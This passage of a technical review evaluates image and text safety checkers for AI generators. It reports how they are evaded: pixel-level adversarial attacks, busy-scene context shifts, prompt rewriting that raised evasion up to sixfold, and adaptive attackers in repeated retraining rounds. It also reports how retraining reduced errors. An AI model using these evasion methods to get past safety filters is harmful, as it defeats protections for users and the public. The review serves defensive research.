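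This is better evidence than the comparison of the two collections, because the subject stays the same while the style changes. However, the checker had classified every original correctly, so any change to the pictures could only lower its score. The score fell steadily as the styles got stronger, which suggests that the effect is real, but 17 pictures are too few to show how large it is. Some operators may also allow painted nudes. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content regardless of style, and a checker trained on their labels would do the same.

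### Tiny changes to the pixels

An image checker can also fail on a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Someone with full access to a checker can compute which small pixel changes would most increase its error. Qu and colleagues applied three methods of this kind, along with plain random noise, to pictures that each checker had classified correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still got right. Two of the methods, PGD (projected gradient descent) and DeepFool, refine the changes over many steps. The first three columns of figures cover AI-made pictures only:

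| Checker | Random noise | PGD | DeepFool | Average of all four, real | Average of all four, AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 99.9% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 0.3% | 8.2% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| LLaVA | 95.9% | 58.7% | 46.9% | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.9% | 56.5% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 63.4% |

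The averages overstate the robustness of the older checkers because random noise, which rarely fools any checker, makes up a quarter of the score. The older checkers got almost nothing right against PGD and at most 11.5% right against DeepFool. The vision-language models did much better against both, although DeepFool still fooled them more than half the time. These attacks may also be less effective on a model that answers in sentences than on a small classifier.

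Qu and colleagues attacked seven image safety checkers and found that robust accuracy was up to 10 points lower on AI-made pictures than on real ones. Every checker in the table except InstructBLIP had lower robust accuracy on AI-made pictures. They also found that the checkers tended to be less confident about AI-made pictures before any attack, so smaller changes to the image were enough to change the verdict.

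This weakness matters less for an ordinary image service than one might conclude from the figures. The user writes a prompt but can't control individual pixels, and the checker examines the picture before the user can edit it. Someone who runs the generator at home could alter the pixels, but could also just switch off the checker. The risk is greater in services that let users upload a picture for editing, because an attacker can alter the picture's pixels before uploading it.

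### What PerspectiveVision gained from retraining

Qu and colleagues then used their labelled pictures to build a better checker, PerspectiveVision. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench and kept the other 20% for testing. Each training example contains a picture, a policy listing the banned categories, and the correct answer.

Some unsafe pictures in the training data are paired with a policy that leaves out the relevant category, and their correct answer is changed to "safe". A picture of a fight, for example, is unsafe under a policy that bans violence but safe under one that bans only nudity. The model can't get both answers right by memorising pictures, so it has to take the policy into account. An operator can then choose which categories to ban without retraining the model.

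PerspectiveVision, a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, reached an F1 of 84.4% on the UnsafeBench test pictures. The original LLaVA scored 54.9% on the full dataset. The test pictures don't seem to be easier than the rest, since GPT-4V scored 71.7% on them and 70.9% on the full set. Fine-tuning therefore raised F1 by roughly 30 points on pictures from the same sources as the training data.

The gain on other pictures is harder to judge. The table compares PerspectiveVision with GPT-4V and with two simpler ways of training a classifier on the same data with CLIP. One adds a trained final layer, and the other adjusts text embeddings, as Q16's developers did. The first column of scores is for familiar sources, and the rest are for five outside datasets:

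| Checker | UnsafeBench test | Moral ratings | AI-made pictures | Nudity | Self-harm | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained layer | 85.9% | 36.5% | 65.4% | 95.4% | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| CLIP, adjusted text | 68.7% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 93.1% |
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4% | 55.7% | 67.5% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4V | 71.7% | 53.2% | 57.7% | 99.1% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

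The trained layer has the best score on familiar sources but the worst average on the outside datasets, 70.3%. The version with adjusted text embeddings averages 80.2% on the outside datasets, despite having the lowest score on familiar sources. An operator who retrained a checker and compared these two versions only on familiar sources would therefore choose the one that does worse on outside data.

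On the outside datasets, the paper's individual scores average 81.5% for PerspectiveVision and 78.9% for GPT-4V. The paper reports averages of 83.6% and 83.0%, which don't match those scores. Either way, PerspectiveVision's lead is less than 3 points, compared with 13 on familiar pictures. One likely reason for the larger lead on familiar pictures is that PerspectiveVision was trained on the judgements of the same three annotators who labelled that test, while GPT-4V had only the written definitions.

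On the outside datasets, the retrained LLaVA's largest lead over GPT-4V was about 10 points, on the AI-made pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute this lead to the AI-made pictures in their training data. That is plausible, but they didn't train a version without those pictures. They also don't report the original LLaVA's results on the outside datasets, so the comparison with GPT-4V doesn't measure how much retraining helped there.

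Fine-tuning also made PerspectiveVision more robust to deliberate pixel noise, even though none of its training pictures contained any. Its average robust accuracy was 95.2% on UnsafeBench pictures and 91.2% on AI-made pictures from outside that dataset, compared with 56% to 73% for the two vision-language models that had not been fine-tuned. Qu and colleagues again credit the varied AI-made pictures in the training data, but the model may have become more confident because it had learned to give a short answer in a fixed form.

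### Unsafe content in an ordinary scene

The problem with crowded pictures persisted when larger models replaced CLIP. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what they call context shifts, in which the unsafe part of a picture stays the same but the harmless surroundings change. Most checkers easily catch a nude figure alone in an empty room but may miss the same figure among clothed people.

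Xie and colleagues used image generators and other AI tools to make 36,000 varied unsafe pictures. Checkers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. Nudity is what checkers usually handle best, so a 36% miss rate is poor. The researchers also used the missed pictures to train a language model that rewrites prompts. Its rewrites made evasion up to six times as likely and also worked on commercial services.

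The researchers made these pictures to find failures, so the rates don't predict how often a checker would fail in a live service. The rates also cover only unsafe pictures. A checker that missed only 4.1% of them might have done so by also blocking many harmless pictures of crowds, so an operator would need its false positive rate on similar scenes before preferring it.

Context shifts also show that an image safety checker can be evaded even though it ignores the prompt's wording. The attacker only has to ask for a busier picture, without disguising anything in the text. A prompt filter might catch such a request easily because the text still names the forbidden subject. The checker and the filter therefore have different weaknesses here, and a service that uses both is better protected than the miss rates suggest.

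Xie and colleagues describe using the misses only for the attack, though such misses look ideal for retraining. Their abstract reports no checker retrained on them, so the study leaves open whether retraining would close the gap. ShieldGemma 2 and DALL·E 3's image classifier offer more direct evidence because their developers trained them on difficult pictures.

A developer who wanted to retrain a checker on the pictures it missed would also need matching safe pictures. Suppose the checker misses dogs in the background of busy parks. If the developer adds a thousand of those pictures, all labelled "unsafe", the checker may learn that busy parks are unsafe. Each picture therefore needs to be paired with one of the same park without the dog, for the same reason that Latent Guard needed safe versions of its prompts. Image-editing models make this fairly easy because they can change one part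 of a picture and leave the rest alone.

Checking each part of the picture separately, as Rando and colleagues suggested, could help without retraining. A dog that fills 2% of the picture fills most of its own crop. But more checks also produce more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless crops and its mistakes are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless pictures split into ten crops. Cropping also removes context, such as whether a knife is next to a loaf of bread or at someone's throat. *USD* (2025) addresses this by using a scene graph, which describes the objects in a picture and how they relate to each other, instead of one embedding for the whole image.

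Weak checkers also distort the research that relies on them. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on current commercial generators and found that widely used image judges either missed real violations or counted harmless borderline pictures as successful attacks. Earlier attacks had reported success rates of up to about 30%, but these rates fell to nearly zero under stricter criteria calibrated against human labels. This adds to the evidence from Quaye and colleagues, whose three classifiers disagreed widely about the same pictures.

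### Checking a picture while it forms

An image checker normally needs the finished picture, but some newer detectors examine the generator's internal numbers after a few steps, when the picture still looks like random noise. This can work because the generator sets the broad layout very early. In an example from the *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, the generator received a bloody prompt for the first step only and a harmless prompt about a dog for the rest, and the finished picture still contained blood.

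Wukong stops within roughly the first ten of about 50 generation steps and checks the partly formed image for seven unsafe concepts. It reuses the layers that the generator uses to connect words with regions of the image, so it needs little extra training. Its developers report that it is about as accurate as ordinary image checkers and uses much less computation.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* describes a simpler detector, a small network that examines the noise the generator predicts at step 5 of 50. Its developers trained it on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 harmless photo captions, but no attack prompts. Its accuracy was 91% on openly worded prompts and 94% on attack prompts. To catch 95% of the openly worded prompts, it would have to block 26% of harmless prompts, far more than it would to catch the same share of attack prompts.

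Both detectors work inside the generator, but they learned different things. Wukong's developers labelled each finished picture, so the same prompt could count as safe on one run and unsafe on another. The simpler detector's training data counts every I2P prompt as unsafe, even though many of them produce harmless pictures. That detector is in effect a prompt filter with an unusual input, and it may partly have learned to tell I2P's style from that of captions. A detector that recognised the picture itself should improve as the picture gets clearer, but this one's accuracy fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then returned to 90% at step 50.

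Early detection saves little computing when few requests are unsafe. Stopping at step 10 of 50 saves 80% of the work on a blocked request, but if only 1% of requests are unsafe, that is less than 1% of the service's total. Speed may be the more useful gain, because harmless requests no longer have to wait for a separate check at the end. However, the detector fits only one generator, while an ordinary image checker can examine a picture from any source. Tests of the simpler detector covered three older versions of Stable Diffusion and used a separately extracted signal for each.

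## Image checkers retrained on their own errors: ShieldGemma 2 and company filters

Google and OpenAI have each published error rates for an image checker trained with and without difficult pictures. Adding the pictures mainly reduced false alarms in Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) and mainly improved detection of small unsafe areas in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 filter (2023).

Google used the mistakes of an older text model, and OpenAI made artificial images of a kind that its filter often missed, so neither company simply trained its checker on the checker's own mistakes.

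### How ShieldGemma 2 scores a picture

In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues describe a checker with 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned from Google's open vision-language model Gemma 3. It receives a picture and one written policy, and has to begin its output with "Yes" if the picture violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. A formula turns the probabilities of these two words into a score between 0 and 1:

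score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL (log-likelihood) is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. T and α are settings that can make the score less extreme. With T at 1 and α at 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.70.

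Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on three policies against sexually explicit pictures, dangerous content such as bomb-making or the promotion of terrorism, and violence or gore. The violence policy bans only shocking or gratuitous violence, which leaves many pictures of fights allowed. An operator can write a different policy, such as a ban on pictures of dogs, but Zeng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model for any others. They also warn that it isn't designed for pictures that become harmful only through text written across them.

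### Pictures from Imagen and the web, labels from Gemini

Zeng and colleagues varied the training pictures by having a program build lists of topics, sub-topics, settings, places and art styles, then combine entries from each list into a prompt. For a policy banning images of dogs, "puppies", "advertising", "Kenya" and "pixel art" might become "a pixel-art puppy on a billboard in Nairobi". Google's image generator Imagen made about 10,000 pictures per policy from these prompts. The range of styles should help with paintings and drawings, which the older checkers in UnsafeBench often misjudged.

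Another 120,000 pictures came from a collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. Zeng and colleagues ran a text classifier on the captions of a large random sample and kept pictures whose captions it rated more than 10% likely to violate a policy. This low threshold admits many harmless pictures on sensitive subjects, which are useful as hard benign examples. However, filtering by caption excludes violent photographs with innocent captions.

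Gemini 2 Flash, a general model from Google, labelled the pictures. Its instructions included the policy, a few worked examples, and a direction to break each decision into smaller questions. Half of the examples then used to train ShieldGemma 2 had a plain yes or no as the answer, and the other half added a short reason.

Labeling data with Gemini saves a lot of human work, especially when the policy changes. For the text model *ShieldGemma* (2024), three people judged each of 15,000 examples, 10,500 of them for training. But ShieldGemma 2 also learns Gemini's mistakes from the automatic labels.

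### Borderline pictures from a text model's mistakes

Zeng and colleagues added what they call borderline adversarial data. They generated image prompts that the earlier ShieldGemma, a text model, classified differently from a much larger judge based on Gemini, then made pictures from those prompts. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged some of the prompts and wrongly passed others. If a policy banned images of dogs, for example, it might flag "a hot dog stand on a beach" but pass "man's best friend chasing a stick".

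This differs from the retraining loop described earlier because nobody searched for pictures that ShieldGemma 2 itself misclassified. A prompt that is hard for a text model to classify can produce an easy picture, as the euphemism above does when it produces an obvious dog. A small dog in a crowded park, however, is easy to recognise in the prompt but hard to see in the picture. The method should therefore be good at finding subjects close to the edge of a policy, but less good at finding pictures whose subject is hard to see.

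Looking for disagreements with a stronger judge finds a model's confident mistakes directly, while the common alternative of picking examples the model is unsure about can miss them. The first ShieldGemma's developers mostly used that alternative, choosing texts with scores near 0.5, but they added some high-confidence examples in case the model was confidently wrong.

Selecting prompts on which the two models disagree also picks out the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong about 3% of prompts, the small model is wrong about 15%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 17.1% of prompts, and the judge is wrong in about 15% of those disagreements, five times its usual error rate. Labelling the finished pictures separately should correct some of these errors, but if another Gemini model does the labelling, it may make the same mistakes as the judge. Having people check the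 disagreements would be a sensible use of a small labelling budget.

### What the borderline data gained

To measure the effect of the borderline pictures, Zeng and colleagues trained a second version without them and compared the two versions on about 500 test pictures per policy. F1 is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high. The last column is an estimate based on the published rates and the share of violating pictures in each test.

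| Policy | Borderline data? | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Safe pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | No | 91.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% | About 27 of 165 |
| Dangerous content | Yes | 95.6% | 91.9% | 93.7% | About 14 of 165 |
| Violence | No | 76.1% | 89.6% | 82.3% | About 45 of 340 |
| Violence | Yes | 80.3% | 90.4% | 85.0% | About 35 of 340 |
| Sexual content | No | 85.9% | 91.4% | 88.6% | About 29 of 305 |
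| Sexual content | Yes | 87.6% | 89.7% | 88.6% | About 25 of 305 |

F1 rose by 2.4 points for dangerous content (the paper's text gives 2.6%) and by 2.7 points for violence. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The version with borderline data caught roughly three more dangerous pictures and one more violent one, but three fewer sexual ones. Training on errors would therefore be more useful to an operator whose filter wrongly refuses many users than to one who wants to stop more unsafe pictures.

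For sexual content, the change looks like the effect of a slightly higher threshold, with fewer pictures flagged and no overall gain. Zeng and colleagues used the best threshold for the full model but don't describe how they set it for the version without borderline data, so the threshold could also explain part of the change in the other two categories. It can't explain all of that change, because both false alarms and misses fell.

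The gains are also small in absolute terms. A difference of 10 false alarms in 340 could easily be chance if it came from two separate samples. Both versions were tested on the same pictures, which makes the comparison more reliable, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. The result for dangerous content, where false alarms roughly halved, is more convincing.

A larger concern is that Zeng and colleagues generated the test pictures with their own pipeline, using the same kind of topic lists and prompts as for the training pictures. The test therefore measures how well the checker does on new pictures similar to those it was trained on. The pipeline includes a step for checking label quality, but the paper doesn't specify who or what did this. If Gemini supplied the test labels, a model trained to imitate Gemini had an advantage.

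Untrained Gemma 3 had an F1 of 84.2% for dangerous content, 82.5% for sexual content and 80.1% for violence. Training without the borderline pictures raised these scores by 7.1, 6.1 and 2.2 points, respectively. For violence, the borderline pictures added slightly more than all the other training data. They may be most valuable where a policy makes a fine distinction, as this one does between violence and gratuitous violence.

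### Catching every violent picture at 40% precision

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small general model, received the same policies. It caught all the violent pictures in the test, but its precision was only 40.2%. About 160 of the 500 pictures were violent, so it must have also flagged about 240 of the 340 safe ones. A checker that flagged every picture would have had a precision of 32%, only a little lower. GPT-4o mini probably treated any violence as a violation, even though the policy bans only gratuitous violence.

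A checker can get a high F1 score even if it can't tell dangerous images from safe ones. LLaVA Guard, tested with its original policy on dangerous content, had an F1 score of 80.3%, with a precision of 67.0% and a detection rate of 100%. But 67% of the test images were dangerous, so a checker that flagged every image would get the same score.

The comparison with GPT-4o mini is somewhat unfair because Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and for Gemma 3, while the other models apparently gave only a yes or no. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over many thresholds. ShieldGemma 2 averaged 89.1% on that measure, an improvement of 12.9% over GPT-4o mini, so the choice of threshold explains only part of the gap.

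Precision would also be much lower on an ordinary service, where violent pictures are rare. Suppose 1% of a million pictures are violent and ShieldGemma 2 keeps the error rates from its test. It would catch about 9,000 of the 10,000 violent pictures and wrongly flag about 103,000 of the 990,000 safe ones, so its precision would be 8%, compared with 80.3% in the test. Everyday pictures are probably easier to classify than the safe pictures in the test, which came from prompts about sensitive subjects. But even with a tenth as many false alarms, they would still outnumber the correct ones.

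A test on 603 outside pictures from UnsafeBench gave mixed results. Zeng and colleagues relabelled the pictures under their own narrower policies, which changed many "unsafe" labels to "safe".

| Checker | Sexual content, F1 | Dangerous content, FPR | Violence, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.2% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1% | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 50.4% | 6.2% | 42.7% |
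| LLaVA Guard, same policy | 42.1% | 31.4% | 59.9% |

ShieldGemma 2 had by far the lowest false positive rate for violence, but its F1 for sexual content was 24 points below its score on Google's own test. Part of that drop could come from a smaller share of unsafe pictures, which tends to lower F1. For dangerous content, it blocked more safe pictures than GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3, but it caught 100% of the dangerous ones, while those two caught 80%. So few dangerous pictures remained after relabelling that this gap may be only a handful of images.

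The outside test didn't include the version without borderline data, so it's unknown whether the borderline pictures help on test pictures unlike Google's own. Running that version on the same 603 pictures would have been a way to find out with little extra work. Google's *Model cards* list, which had entries up to November 2026, still shows ShieldGemma 2 as the newest model in the series.

### Five changes to the DALL·E 3 classifier

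OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a much older system, but it documents unusually clearly how one image filter improved. The filter screened for "racy" images, meaning nudity or sexual content. It combined a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small trained network that produced a score.

OpenAI first labelled the training pictures by running a text classifier on their prompts. This mislabelled many pictures because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. OpenAI then relabelled the pictures with Microsoft's image classifier, and people checked 1,024 pictures to choose the classifier's threshold.

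They next addressed pictures with a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless scene. Starting with 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures, they pasted a racy picture over a fifth of the area of a harmless one and labelled the result "racy". To keep the classifier from learning to detect pasting, they also made a safe version of each, with a harmless picture pasted in the same place.

The last change came at the time of use. The classifier had looked only at the centre of each picture, so OpenAI had it check three overlapping crops and keep the highest score. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above:

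| Version | General test, detection rate | General test, FPR | Early-trial pictures, detection rate | Hard pictures caught, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1 |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 7 |
| Cleaned labels | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 31 |
| Pasted pictures | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 41 |
| Three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 50 |

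Cleaning the labels helped more than any other single step. It cut false alarms by over 40% and more than tripled the number of hard images caught, without adding any new attacks to the training data. This is good evidence that an operator should fix doubtful labels before collecting more red-team attacks.

The pasted pictures had a narrower effect. They improved detection on the 64 hard pictures, many of which had small offensive areas, but made no difference on the early-trial pictures. The hard set is small, and if the developers used it to decide which changes to keep, the score of 50 out of 64 overstates how well the checker would do on new pictures.

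The general test gave exactly the same rates with one crop and with three, for both the original and the final classifier. This is surprising, since extra checks normally produce some extra false alarms. The test probably contained only square pictures, for which all three crops are the same. If so, it couldn't have detected any false alarms added by the extra crops.

OpenAI also had a set of red-team pictures, which the card describes as a test set, not training data. The original classifier already had an AUROC of 98.4% on this set, and the version with pasted pictures had 98.8%. With the same changes, AUROC on the early-trial pictures rose from 63.7% to 85.1%. A developer who tested only on the red-team set would have seen little improvement.

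Other parts of the same card are much less precise. Early users got some forbidden pictures, such as nudity in a medical setting. OpenAI used these examples to improve the system but reports no result. Red teamers found that they could replace a forbidden word with harmless words describing how the thing looks, and OpenAI took this as a reason to use several layers of filters. OpenAI also reports that sexual pictures from innocent-sounding test prompts "dropped to 0.7%", but gives no starting figure.

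### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when image generation moved into its main chat model, mentions lessons from running DALL·E and the video generator Sora. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the filters. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times, and counted how many of the violating pictures each layer of filtering would have caught. The system's "thinking" mode lets it reason about a request before drawing.

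| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

These figures help in deciding which guard to retrain. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violating pictures, and the prompt layer caught 60 of them, or 69%. The prompt layer caught a similar share of all violating pictures, 77%, so the two layers had largely different weaknesses. In thinking mode, the image layer mattered more because the prompt layer missed more than half of the violating pictures.

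The lower detection rates in thinking mode don't necessarily mean the filters were worse. In this mode the model turns many unsafe requests into safe pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. Those that did were probably harder to recognise. A filter's detection rate can therefore fall when the generator improves, even if the filter hasn't changed, which makes comparisons between product versions unreliable.

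The April card has no results for an earlier filter and no false positive rate. It attributes improvements in the safety model to "new training", and the September card for Images 2.5 repeats almost the same sentence. OpenAI also compared Images 2.5 as a whole with Images 2.0. The share of test prompts that gave the user an unsafe picture was 1.64% for Images 2.0, 1.09% for the stronger of the two Images 2.5 models and 1.41% for the other. Neither drop was statistically significant.

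Even a significant drop wouldn't have shown that retraining the filter worked, because the generator had changed too. For the stronger model, the guards blocked a smaller share of prompts (21.9%, down from 23.1%), while more prompts led to safe pictures. Readers also can't combine the two cards into a longer record. Images 2.0 let through unsafe pictures in about 0.9% of its standard-mode attempts in the April test and 1.64% in the September one, so the tests clearly differed.

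Some updates to these filters may not involve retraining. OpenAI's open safety models, gpt-oss-safeguard, read the operator's policy each time they judge a text, so a team can change the policy without training a new classifier, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. But a clearer policy can't help a model that fails to see something in an image, such as a dog in the background. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks. It also describes how OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what its internal policy-reading model should examine. Anything those classifiers miss may never reach the better model.

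OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6 and a separate one for a classifier that detects sexual images of children. Disclosure is especially important for such classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that some vendors train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method can miss a picture that hides the child's face, and buyers usually can't tell which method a product uses.

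### Google and Black Forest Labs

Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) describe safety in nearly identical words. Specialist teams attacked the models by hand, and the results helped to "improve the model and inform decision-making". Both cards list safety filtering among the protections and give detailed scores for picture quality and editing, but neither gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for the filtering. Google has published much more about ShieldGemma 2, a checker it gives away, than it does in these cards about the filters on its own image products.

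Without published false positive rates, users have to work out for themselves whether a filter has changed. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user complained that the image filter had begun to block ordinary fashion pictures, including sleepwear. Another user described similar trouble with a virtual try-on tool for clothes. Two complaints don't establish how common the problem was or that an update caused it, but a retrained filter could cause this kind of harm if its training data had too few harmless pictures of people in light clothing.

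Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, hired a company called Alice for red teaming. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes specialists who wrote hundreds of attack prompts, focusing on child safety and sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. Alice reports that the findings "informed retraining and enforcement improvements", but gives no error rates before or after. The retraining also seems to have involved FLUX itself, since the early weaknesses Alice describes were in versions of the generator from before it had safety training. The case study is also an advertisement, since Alice sells red teaming, and it can't show whether any filter learned from the attacks.

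## Whether retraining keeps up with new attacks

Attackers keep changing their prompts, so the result of a single round of retraining is weak evidence of how long a guard stays useful. The most informative experiment would retrain a guard, run new attacks against the retrained version, retrain it again, and track detection and false positives throughout. A literature search found no such experiment on an image generator's guard.

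Two studies partly test whether retraining keeps up with new attacks. The retraining experiment in *AEIOU* covered only one round. Muneer and Woo trained their filter on attacks from the start but didn't retrain it on those that still got through.

The closest evidence on repeated rounds of retraining comes from guards for text chatbots, and it may not fully apply to image generators. A chatbot can follow long instructions and decode elaborate disguises, but many image generators can handle only a fairly short description, so their attackers have fewer ways to disguise a request. Labels are also less reliable for image prompts because the same prompt can produce different images from run to run.

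### What retraining could teach a guard

The argument for repeated retraining is that an attack prompt must both get past the guard and produce the forbidden result, and each round blocks some of the prompts that can do both. If the developer also trains the guard on harmless prompts that use the same disguise, the guard can't rely on the disguise and has to learn to distinguish requests by their meaning. That should block a whole family of attacks. People who only copy published attacks would then fail, and other attackers would need more skill, time and attempts.

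Retraining may not keep up because attackers can adapt to each updated defence. People can word a request in endless ways, and a training set holds only the wordings somebody has already found. Automatic attack tools also produce stock phrases and odd strings, and a guard can score almost perfectly just by recognising them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks tailored to each of 12 well-known defences fully or substantially broke them.

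| Test of the retrained guard | If it learned the meaning | If it learned the marks of known tools |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same attack | Catches nearly all | Catches nearly all |
| An altered version of the attack | Catches most | Misses many |
| An unrelated attack | Improves somewhat | Hardly improves |
| An attacker who adapts to the guard | Needs more attempts | Soon succeeds as often as before |

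The most common test uses new prompts from the same attack, so it doesn't measure whether retraining keeps up with new attacks. SafeGuider had low miss rates on held-out collections, but those attacks closely resembled its training data, so the results don't answer the question either. The adaptive test of GuardT2I was better suited to the question, but nobody retrained that guard afterwards.

### A thousand variations on one attack

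In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can learn from very few attacks. They gave the defender as little as one successful example of each of six known ways to attack chatbots. A language model then tried 1,000 times per method to write imitations that kept the disguise but changed the harmful request. Under the dog ban, this would be like turning one riddle about a dog into a thousand similar riddles about other forbidden subjects.

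The best of five defences fine-tuned the guard, Llama Guard 2, on the observed attacks, imitations of them and ordinary harmless queries. Peng and colleagues then set its threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, to keep the comparison fair. With one observed example of each attack, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average across three chatbots. For altered versions that the guard hadn't seen, it fell by 93.6%. If half of all attacks had worked before, about 0.2% of the same kind and 3.2% of the altered versions would work afterwards.

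Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% with them, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. Another defence, a set of automatically written text patterns, also did well on the familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the fine-tuned guard did. This suggests that the patterns captured the attacks' wording, while the guard learned something more general.

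However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance and didn't search for prompts that would beat the retrained guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to evade it. The harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably makes the refusal rate look better than it would on other traffic.

The method also depends on somebody noticing the first attack before it does much harm. An image service could accept that risk for company logos, but not for sexual images of children.

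### Repeated rounds

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of attack and defense on a text guard. In each round, an automatic attacker tried to beat the latest version of the guard, and a defending program then wrote new rules for the guard. The share of attacks blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and the number of turns the attacker needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1 on average. False positives stayed very low throughout.

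This is closer to adding concepts to Latent Guard's list than to retraining, since the guard's underlying model didn't change. The attacker needed about seven times as many turns, but 55% of the final attacks still succeeded. Eleven turns take a program little effort, though they would matter on a service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, retrained a guard model in 20 rounds of only 500 examples each. In every round, an attacker with a growing collection of disguises searched for prompts that the current guard misjudged. They kept some families of attack out of the whole process to test whether the guard learned anything general. The share of these held-out attacks that passed fell from 54% for an early guard to 26% for a late one. When the attacker used only its first 50 disguises, 49% of the held-out attacks still passed.

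More training on the same disguises therefore seems to have helped little with unfamiliar ones, whereas training on a steady supply of new disguises halved the misses. That is real progress, but a quarter of the attacks absent from the guard's training still passed. The test was also fairly mild, because Qi and colleagues generated the held-out attacks once and didn't adapt them to the guard.

Their results with an adapting attacker are less encouraging. A later version of the attacker got past an early guard 84% of the time. Their attack also succeeded 92% to 100% of the time against four chatbots that two earlier projects had hardened through similar cycles. Repeated rounds against one attacker apparently gave those chatbots little protection from another.

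*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor Technologies has updated a text guard in commercial use since April 2026. When something new gets past the guard, staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 safe and unsafe examples, and the system keeps 50% to 70% of them for training. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process.

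The table follows the guard's F1 on six threats, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them. Three are disguises, and three are subjects that the guard hadn't covered:

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese wording | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
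| False claims about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Each round of training fixed the guard's weakness to the family of attacks it targeted, but helped much less against families targeted in later rounds. The first five rounds raised the score on mathematical notation by only 11 points in total, and the sixth, which targeted it, added another 28.

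The filter generalized to new examples within the attack families it was trained on. For each of the three disguises, Ming and colleagues tested it on prompts from published attacks of the same kind that they hadn't used for training, and its final F1 was between 92% and 97%.

They give false positive rates for two of the threats. On gambling, detection rose from 42.6% with the original guard to 98.9% after retraining, while false positives fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. On role-play, the original guard already caught 97.4% of the unsafe prompts but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut the false positive rate to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged. As with ShieldGemma 2's borderline pictures, nearly all of the gain was in fewer false positives.

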